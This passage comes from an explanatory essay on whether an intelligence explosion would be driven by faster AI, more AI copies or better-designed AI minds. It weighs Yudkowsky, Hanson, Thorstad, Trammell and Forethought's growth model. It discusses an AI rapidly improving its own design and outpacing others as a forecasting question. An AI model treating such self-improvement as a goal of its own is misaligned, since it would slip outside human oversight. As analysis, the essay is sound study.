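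Tadepalli separates the two because the standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the equation, adding copies always helps, whatever the copies are like, and the exponent λ never changes. Evidence about human groups can test at least whether λ stays constant.

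### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, according to *Kasparov versus the World*. They voted on each move after discussing it in an online forum and reading recommendations from four strong teenage players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

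Yudkowsky used the game as evidence that human minds combine badly. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and their brains together had about 10<sup>18</sup> synapses (connections between neurons), compared with Kasparov's 10<sup>14</sup>. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most voters were too weak to contribute much, but he still thought the comparison was informative because AIs, unlike people, could have copied the best player's skill to every member of the group.

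Yudkowsky later added a correction in a footnote. Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he could see their reasoning but they could not see his. Yudkowsky wrote that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Kasparov also had help. The Independent reported that he, two assistants and various computers had already spent more than 100 hours on the game.

The remaining evidence favours groups more than Yudkowsky's original reading did. The World Team played far better than its individual members could have. Marko and Haworth describe its tenth move as a genuine innovation that surprised Kasparov, and he said that the middle of the game could have gone either way. But from that move on, the voters followed the suggestions of the group around one adviser, Irina Krush, rather than adding up their own opinions. Krush supported her recommendations with detailed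 arguments from the forum and from other analysts. Moves that experts considered obviously bad still sometimes got up to 10% of the vote. Anyone on the team could have a good idea, but the team needed a small group to find the good ideas and explain them to everyone else.

A large group does not always manage this. In 2024, Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, also beat "the World" in an online game. McShane (2024) attributes the win to Anand's choice of a murky opening, which gave the World many chances to go wrong.

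### Why more scientists do not bring proportionally more science

Yudkowsky judges that an extra decade does more for science than extra scientists. There are several possible reasons for this, and they have different implications for AI. He considers two that are fairly charitable to scientists. One is that problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add people, although he finds it hard to see who would coordinate this outside a planned business like Intel's. The other, which also appears in the case for speed, is that the important discoveries may have to come in order. He writes that under either explanation, AIs that spread onto new hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do.

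In his other explanations, which he finds more plausible, human institutions are at fault. New theories may have to wait for the defenders of old ones to retire. Governments can produce more PhDs without knowing how to produce more good scientists. Yudkowsky also wonders why a company of ten people often seems about as innovative as one of ten thousand. He suggests that an organisation has room for between one and five "heroes", and that everyone else sees those positions are taken and stops trying. He finds this last explanation less than convincing and admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

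In the growth equation, harder problems mean a high β, and discoveries that must be made in sequence mean a low λ. Institutional faults also lower λ, but only for humans. We cannot use historical growth rates to distinguish these explanations, because each can make progress slow relative to the number of scientists.

Studies of teams provide some more direct evidence. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. This suggests that a field cannot simply replace many small groups with one big one. It does not prove that size makes a team less original, since well-defined problems may attract larger teams.

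Software engineers know a related problem as Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large project at IBM, warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the law to teams of people and AI systems, and describes communication overhead as growing with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Organisations avoid most of this communication by dividing into departments, but then one department may repeat another's work or miss a result it needs.

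Duplication alone can make the parallel penalty worse as a group grows. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas to test, and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will test between nine and ten different ideas on average. A hundred will test about 63, and a thousand will test practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in staff multiplies the useful work by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. Better coordination would let a hundred researchers test all 100 ideas, but in a group of a thousand, the other nine hundred would still have nothing new to do until the results suggested further ideas. A constant λ of 0.6 would predict a fourfold gain from every tenfold increase, however large the group became.

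### Trammell's ceiling

The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI models this difficulty in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper begins with a difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output of goods. If it doubles its research staff and the two halves do the same work, the second copy of each discovery is almost worthless. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

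Standard models include diminishing returns to adding researchers, but they place no limit on how fast progress can get. With Forethought's parameter values, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster, and more researchers would make it faster still. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, adding engineers cannot remove the wait.

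He therefore adds a variable called "parallelization technology", which covers whatever people need to divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. Useful research input equals the input available or the amount this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. This ceiling can rise. Better robots may make it possible to rebuild the factory much faster, and Anthropic's agent teams, a system for coordinating many AI agents, let one project make good use of more computing power. Trammell thinks the ceiling has seldom mattered so far because fields usually ran short of researchers first, but that could change if automation suddenly provides millions of them.

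The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research input, the standard forecast is unchanged.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

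A simplified calculation with the growth equation shows how fast the ceiling on useful copies must rise for progress to accelerate. Suppose that the number of copies that can work usefully grows as *S*<sup>θ</sup>, while the number available grows in proportion to *S*. If θ is below 1, the ceiling eventually limits how many copies can contribute, and each doubling then takes 2<sup>β−θλα</sup> times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if θ is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 1.2, θ must exceed about 0.83. With θ at 0.9, the loop still accelerates, but software has to double fifty times before the pace doubles, compared with twenty without a ceiling. With θ at 0.8, the loop slows down. If *r* were 3, a θ of 0.4 would be enough for acceleration. A ceiling that rises only slightly more slowly than the number of available copies could therefore stop the acceleration if the true *r* is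 close to Forethought's central value, but not if it is much higher.

Under Trammell's argument, a historical estimate of *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but an estimate above 1 is not enough to predict one. Forecasters also need to know how quickly research is becoming easier to divide, which hardly anyone has studied. The past record provides little guidance, because no field has ever gained researchers as quickly as AI research would after full automation.

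The growth equation also leaves out the minimum length of each round, which Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Once rounds reach that minimum, the equation stops applying, even if the number of copies keeps growing.

Trammell proposes measuring the effect by giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and recording how much progress each population makes. One suitable problem is making the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient. Fixing the time would help to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a problem that people have worked on for years. The experiment could show at what point additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools move that point. His underlying paper also suggests examining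 past improvements to NanoGPT. Improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, but those that work only in combination probably had to be found one after another.

### Copies that share their skills and their mistakes

Evidence from human groups may underestimate what AI copies can do together. People spend years in education before they can contribute to a field, and some of the best cannot pass on what makes them good. A new copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned. Yudkowsky points out that none of Kasparov's opponents could analyse a position carefully and then give that state of mind to a hundred others, to each explore a slightly different continuation. Software may be able to do something close to this.

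Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate. Copies can start with the same background information and share code and experiment records without a training period. Unlike people, they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects these advantages to bring a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. A million copies would still need a million different useful things to do, and some of their experiments would still involve steps that have to be done in sequence. *Failing to Explore* (2026) proves that, for two kinds of search problem, separate parallel attempts cannot beat a single attempt that makes the best use of the same total budget.

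AI researchers are easy to copy, but identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, could have the same problem even if each were as clever as Einstein.

A standard formula from statistics shows how severe this can be. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate how promising an idea is, that they are equally accurate, and that any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

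$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and a million copies are worth ten. The formula applies to copies that judge the same question, and it does not limit how many separate programs they can write. But research also depends on choosing what to try. If computing power for experiments is scarce, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues, additional AI researchers are worth running only if their ideas are better than those of the best people.

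Trammell expects the lack of variety to be temporary. Neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so further training could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size. To do this, a company would have to give its copies different experiences or ways of thinking, and it would then gain from changing the minds as well as from adding more of them.

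## The case that larger and better-designed minds drive it

Yudkowsky expects most of an intelligence explosion to come from changing the minds themselves, rather than running them faster or making more copies. His main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzee neurons fire at about the same speed as ours, so speed did not make humans the dominant species. Our ancestors' brains grew, and the algorithms inside them improved.

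### From natural selection to self-improvement

The argument starts with how little time evolution seems to have needed for each gain in intelligence. Natural selection works on random mutations, without foresight, and its method did not change as mammals evolved. Yet it turned an ape's brain into a human one within a few million years. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, lived about four million years ago. *Homo erectus* appeared roughly two million years later, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.6 million years after that. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

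Yudkowsky then asks what happens when a mind supplies the improvements itself. Let *P* be the total effort that has gone into improving minds, and *I* the intelligence that results. Natural selection applied effort at a roughly steady rate, but in a feedback loop the rate depends on the intelligence already reached. In symbols,

$$I = a\,P^{m}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b\,I$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution followed a linear or somewhat steeper curve, so *m* is 1 or a little more. If *m* is exactly 1, the loop gives exponential growth. If it is above 1, each doubling of intelligence takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

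Fossils cannot determine *m* precisely. Nobody knows whether *Homo erectus* gained as much intelligence over *Australopithecus* as we gained over *Homo erectus*, and Yudkowsky calls his own comparison incredibly oversimplified. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, the later gains took more selection than the dates suggest, and *m* is lower than it looks.

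The constant *b* matters as much. It measures how good a mind of given intelligence is at improving minds, and evolution provides no evidence about it. An AI that can find only trivial improvements will stall unless people help it. Yudkowsky expects most systems either to stall or to take off quickly, with few in between, because slow but steady progress leads to fast progress.

He adds that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and the brains we use to write software evolved largely to understand and outwit other people. He knows of no reason why intelligence should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level.

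An AI would also have a strong incentive to change its own design before it tried anything slower, because quick returns can be reinvested sooner. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the whole year.

### Why brains grew as their algorithms improved

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains by Yudkowsky's figure, and somewhat over three times by others. He thinks that most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly in the algorithms rather than in brain size. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

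Our ancestors became more intelligent over five million years without needing a hundredfold increase in brain size, though their algorithms also improved. So steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware.

The growth of brains also provides some evidence about the value of size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, the animal could make do with a smaller brain or use the saved energy, and perhaps more, for extra thought. More efficient light bulbs offer a similar choice. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting, but others may use so much more light that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Hominid brains grew as their algorithms improved, so Yudkowsky infers that a larger brain still brought extra thought that helped its owner leave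 descendants.

A small model shows what this requires. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms and *B* the energy that the brain uses, so that the amount of thought is *AB*. Suppose that the benefit of thought is (*AB*)<sup>σ</sup>, where σ is between 0 and 1, and that every unit of energy costs the same. The brain with the greatest benefit after costs then has a size of

$$B \propto A^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

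Under this formula, better algorithms always favour a larger brain. If the benefit rose only with the logarithm of thought, the best size would stay the same, and if returns diminished faster than that, brains would shrink. The growth of brains in the fossil record therefore suggests that returns diminished more slowly than logarithmically, at least over the range of brains that evolved.

But the model also shows why the fourfold ratio is hard to interpret. A brain four times as large could reflect algorithms that were four times as efficient (if σ is a half) or sixteen times as efficient (if σ is a third). A richer diet, perhaps with meat and cooking, could also have made energy easier to obtain and supported larger brains without any change in algorithms.

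We also can't conclude much from the fact that brains stopped growing. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which would explain why nobody has a triple-sized head, even if such people would have been superintelligent. This limit does not seem to have been strict, because some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Yudkowsky concludes that recent selection for larger brains was weak. But it could have been weak even if larger brains helped people make discoveries, because selection depends on how many descendants people have. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

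Increasing a mind's size can make improvements to its design more valuable, and vice versa. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1%. It is a terrible purchase for a company worth ten million dollars but an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to a mind with more hardware. If our ancestors' brains had been no larger than a spider's, most improvements to their algorithms would have brought too little benefit to spread.

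So size alone might start the loop. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor by piling up uranium and graphite. The pile could sustain a chain reaction once it was large enough, although the new layers were much like the old ones. Yudkowsky imagines a group that takes an AI with some ability to improve itself and runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Each improvement the AI found would then be worth more. He sees no way to estimate how likely this is, and says size is the kind of investment he knows least about.

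### Brain size among living people

Comparing people with one another avoids the problem that chimpanzees and humans have different algorithms. In 2013 Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.3, but newer estimates are lower. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found 0.24. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019, using brain scans and reasoning tests from more than 13,000 people in Britain.

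A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain size account for about 6% of the variation in test scores. On average, a person whose brain is a tenth larger than the mean, about one standard deviation, would score three to four points higher. Some of that difference may not be due to brain size, since good childhood nutrition could increase both brain size and test scores.

Von Neumann's scientific output was well over twice that of an average person, but his brain was evidently not twice as large, so differences in design or training must explain most of the gap. Yudkowsky also points out that a brain 25% larger than normal cannot be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. These comparisons are evidence that design matters a great deal at a fixed size. They are weak evidence about the effect of large increases in size, because human brains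 differ in size by tens of per cent, while AI models differ by factors of thousands.

### Whether the largest gains come only once

The reason people have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not may lie outside any one human brain. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell one another what they have learned. The more of our success we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to larger brains and better algorithms. Yudkowsky presents this objection as an argument that continues for several rounds.

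He replies first that language is useful only to minds that can understand what they are told. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The objector can accept this and still point out that nobody, however clever, could have discovered and harnessed electricity alone. Speech and writing let knowledge build up over centuries, and a species that already has them cannot gain them again by becoming more intelligent.

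Perhaps humans have gained only a small part of the possible benefits of communication. Thousands of Einsteins who shared their thoughts directly, as copies of an AI might, could be far more productive than the same number of people who publish papers.

The next objection is that a little communication may matter more than any further increase in it. Suppose a civilisation's achievements depend on how much thought it can accumulate. A hundred million people who share nothing can achieve only what one person can. If they share 1% of their thought, they can achieve a million times as much, but sharing the other 99% multiplies the total by only another hundred. A thousand people who shared everything would still achieve far less than a hundred million who shared 1%.

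Yudkowsky answers that later improvements can matter more than the first step across the threshold. The printing press, for example, only improved on writing, yet it seems to have brought larger returns than either writing or speech.

Another version of the objection is that any mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable. This is true in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, so people there never find a higher form of intelligence. The idea resembles the result in computer science that a very simple computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky finds this version weaker, because someone who could not understand linear algebra could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could do the same. Being able to imitate a better mind is very different from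 having one, and whether great speed could make up for the difference is a separate question.

He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them, especially when we cannot add hardware to our brains or rewrite their algorithms. In a sense every gain comes only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new inventions have kept coming. He also admits that records of past growth can hardly prove or disprove claims about thresholds.

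Experiments can test part of the disagreement. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to more than a hundred chimpanzees and a similar number of two-and-a-half-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others. This supports the view that culture made much of the difference, although the children had most of their mental development ahead of them.

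Language models already learn from human writing, so if numbers and communication explain most of our advantage over chimpanzees, AI can gain the same kind of advantage by adding copies. In that case, better minds may contribute much less than Yudkowsky expects.

### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson also attributes human success mainly to culture. He and Yudkowsky argued about AI on their shared blog in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book with colleagues. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to make better tools, and asked why anyone should expect it to outgrow the rest of the economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that better software would make his team better at writing software. The team's ideas were excellent and influential, but the team did not pull far ahead of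 everyone else.

Hanson thinks a mind's capability comes mostly from its content, the many facts, skills and specialised methods that people have found one at a time. On his account, humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could keep and build on what others had learned, and later progress came from many small innovations in many places. He therefore expects any single discovery about the architecture of minds to add little by comparison, and a project improving its AI to still get most of its useful content from outside. Better AI would then speed up the whole economy, and one system would have little chance of getting far ahead of the others.

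Yudkowsky's main reply is that people accumulated this content while their brains stayed nearly the same, so we cannot infer from its history how quickly better-designed learners would add to it.

Modern language models partly support both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of these models comes mostly from one fairly simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. Engineers did not have to build a separate method for each ability, which favours Yudkowsky's emphasis on general algorithms. But a model can do nothing useful before it is trained on that text, which favours Hanson's emphasis on content. If a mind's design includes what it has learned, much of a language model's design is content that people accumulated over centuries.

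### Thorstad's diminishing returns

Thorstad argued for diminishing returns by noting that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. Yudkowsky calls an extreme version of this position the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the return on mental work *w* is only the natural logarithm of *w*. An AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains 6.908 units. If it also puts those 6.908 units to work, the gain rises to 6.915, and another round changes almost nothing. Under this assumption, millions of von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than a single one.

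The growth of brains in the hominid record is evidence against a rule this strict. But Thorstad could fairly answer that natural selection also improved brains' algorithms over the same period, and took millions of years to do so. The record does not establish that such improvements are easy to find by research.

Whether his gains are linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess and Go, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, so when a rating rises linearly, the ratio of expected scores grows exponentially. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast requires multiplying the precision of those measurements, however good the forecaster is. This constraint comes from the atmosphere, and AI research may be different.

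If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one point to an AI system's score on some test, and each extra point doubles its output as a researcher, then a thousandfold increase adds only three points but makes the system eight times as productive. Thorstad's figures describe the relationship between compute and scores. Forecasting the feedback loop also requires knowing how scores relate to research output, which hardly anyone has measured.

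Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for very fast growth. This moves the argument from hardware to software. Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns as long as *r* exceeds 1, and Thorstad's figures for hardware do not show that *r* is lower.

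### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show

AI companies can change a model's size by much larger factors than evolution changed brain size. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help separate the effects of size from those of other improvements. Both reported pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after learning from a large body of text but before further training turns it into an assistant.

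Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares these losses with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
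|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored ten points more than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points more with almost no improvement in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Anthropic saw a smaller gain of the same kind across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

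These comparisons count against the idea that size has driven most recent progress. But they do not isolate the effect of a better algorithm, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power and models like o3 do more thinking before they answer.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, much less than outsiders had generally assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to improve even faster as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs.

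backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, thinks that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If the most capable models exceeded the limit, size would still have mattered for them. The figure also leaves out the computing power Anthropic used for experiments in search of better algorithms. It shows that a company can improve its models without making each training run much larger, but it does not show that discovering the algorithms took little computing power.

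*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, examined the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then suddenly began falling seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after the change than in the three years before it.

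This could look like design improving at a new pace, perhaps because AI had begun to do the research. But a company can also reduce loss by training a larger model or using more data, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained a series of larger models. On this account, improvements in both size and design had built up and arrived together, without any change in the rate of discovery. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks that other explanations should have to beat it.

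The long flat part of the curve fits that account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Someone who looked only at loss might have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

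It is also unclear how much the recent drop in loss means for capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The sevenfold faster fall in loss is therefore not evidence that minds are improving at that rate.

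### How much design gains depend on size

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less training computation a new method needs to reach a given level of capability. A better way to represent word order and a better way to filter training data both count, although the first changes the algorithm and the second changes the content. A single figure for software progress therefore cannot settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

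The figure is uncertain. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* estimates that algorithms improved text prediction by somewhat less than threefold a year, but performance on useful tasks by about 4.5-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains.

The same improvement can also save more computing power in a larger training run. The most important example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 28 times at around 10<sup>17</sup>. The researchers extrapolate a gain of about 91 times at the scale of the first Transformers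 in 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that the difference keeps growing at larger scales. Yudkowsky's claim that size raises the returns on design therefore holds for at least one of the main advances in AI.

If a loop driven by better design ran in software alone, past estimates of software progress might be too high. Companies would have almost no time to build more hardware, and new algorithms could no longer gain from ever larger training runs.

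Davidson explains the correction with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But the company could also test the new algorithms using only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match that smaller model, the efficiency gain without any growth in hardware is only 2.5-fold.

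The smaller gain is about a quarter less than the larger one on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for *r*. Davidson guesses that companies compare over periods short enough for the true effect to be small, and he asks them to publish the data. Forethought's estimate of *r* already includes a reduction from 3 to 1.7 for fixed hardware scale. If that reduction reflects the same effect and should have been only a quarter, the final estimate would be about 1.6 instead of 1.2. But if an *r* of 1.3 had not yet been corrected for scale, reducing it by a quarter would bring it below the threshold.

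## The case for counting speed, numbers and quality as one quantity

A forecaster can agree with Yudkowsky that better minds will matter most and still use a model in which only the number of researchers grows. To predict when AI will reach some level, the forecaster only needs to know how fast progress is at each moment. If a better-designed mind makes research go 20% faster, and some number of extra copies of the old mind would do the same, both bring the date forward equally. The forecaster can therefore count the better design as that number of copies, without describing what the new minds are like.

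Economists similarly count an engineer who earns twice the base wage as two units of labour, without assuming that the engineer does the same work as two lower-paid colleagues. Gains in speed, numbers and quality can be counted as equal if they have the same effect on the pace of progress. This requires an exchange rate between them, and most of the argument is about where that rate comes from and how far it holds.

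### What counts as a doubling of software

Forethought's growth model measures all software progress in copies. An improvement of any kind counts as one doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. That speedup is 23% with Forethought's central values.

For speed, the parallel penalty λ determines the equivalent number of copies. When λ is 0.6, doubling every researcher's speed is as useful as having about 3.2 times as many copies. There is no such formula for ability, so Forethought relies on evidence. It considers a company that uses a training method twice as efficient to train a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is as useful as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives the experiments more weight and uses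 2, so one copy of the better model is worth four copies of the old one. The other two values would make it worth 3.2 or 5.7.

Using evidence from people requires estimating how brain size affects ability and then how ability affects output. For the first step, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain three times as big would add about 60 if the relationship held that far. The lower correlations in recent brain-scan studies would reduce this to about 40. The second step is to estimate how much more research a person with those extra points would do.

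The exchange rate matters a good deal because it multiplies *r*, the returns to software research. With Forethought's other adjustments unchanged, a rate of 1.7 gives an *r* of about 1.0 and a rate of 2.5 gives about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for the rate of 2. The machine-learning experiments alone would therefore put the loop roughly at the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

Davidson, one of the model's authors, later checked the rate another way. At a rate of 2, a model with ten times the effective compute is worth a hundred copies, which would make research four times as fast. He compared this with an estimate based on a survey in which AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would go if experts replaced its median staff. Combined with an estimate of how much effective compute such a gain in ability would need, the survey implied that research would be only 2.2 times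 as fast. That corresponds to about 14 copies, an exchange rate of 1.1 and an *r* of about 0.7. Davidson noted that 2.2 may be too low, because the compute estimate assumed that some of the compute would go to extra copies and speed. Still, two reasonable methods gave results on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Forethought's definition of full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. A simple count would call this a 900-fold increase in research labour. The model treats the two changes differently. The extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by

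$$30^{\lambda\alpha} = 30^{0.3} \approx 2.8$$

and the extra speed multiplies it by

$$30^{\alpha} = 30^{0.5} \approx 5.5$$

Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. If the whole 900-fold increase had come from copies at normal speed, progress would have been less than 8 times as fast. To match the thirtyfold speed-up with copies alone, the company would need about 290 copies for every one it had, and to match a thousandfold speed-up it would need 100,000. The number of copies needed grows faster than the speed-up, so a model of this kind can convert speed into copies without treating a fast mind as equal to the same amount of thinking spread over a crowd.

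The same formula shows how a company should spend a fixed amount of computation. If the chips can produce *K* steps of thought a second in total, *N* copies at speed *s* use all of it when *Ns* = *K*. The useful thinking they do is then

$$s\,N^{\lambda} = K^{\lambda}\,s^{\,1-\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.6, running a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed produces 2.5 times as much useful thinking. This holds only if a fast step takes no more compute than a slow one.

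Forethought compared its estimate of a 15-fold speed-up in software progress with other estimates. Five AI researchers who considered the same 30-by-30 workforce estimated, on average, that overall progress would be 5 times faster, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software alone. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. Forethought settled on a factor of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would have found the easy improvements before full automation arrived.

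All of these figures hold ability fixed, and changing it can make a large difference. Forethought cites two estimates from *AI 2027*, a scenario and set of forecasts from 2025. A workforce of superhuman coders would make progress 5 times as fast. Such coders match the best human programmers but have weaker research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them). A workforce that also matched the best human researchers would make progress 417 times as fast. With Forethought's exponents, reaching that speed with coders alone would take about 2.5 million times as many of them. The arithmetic is valid, but the extra coders could not plausibly all find useful work, so the number only expresses the gain in ability as an equivalent number of copies.

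### What a tenfold gain might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, works in the opposite direction in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). He starts from a single quantity, effective compute, and asks what kind of workforce it could support. He guesses that each tenfold increase brings three gains together: three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations more ability.

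A standard deviation here measures how much people in one profession differ from one another. In a profession of two million, a person one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and a person three above it ranks about 2,700th. A person five above it would be slightly better than the best in the profession.

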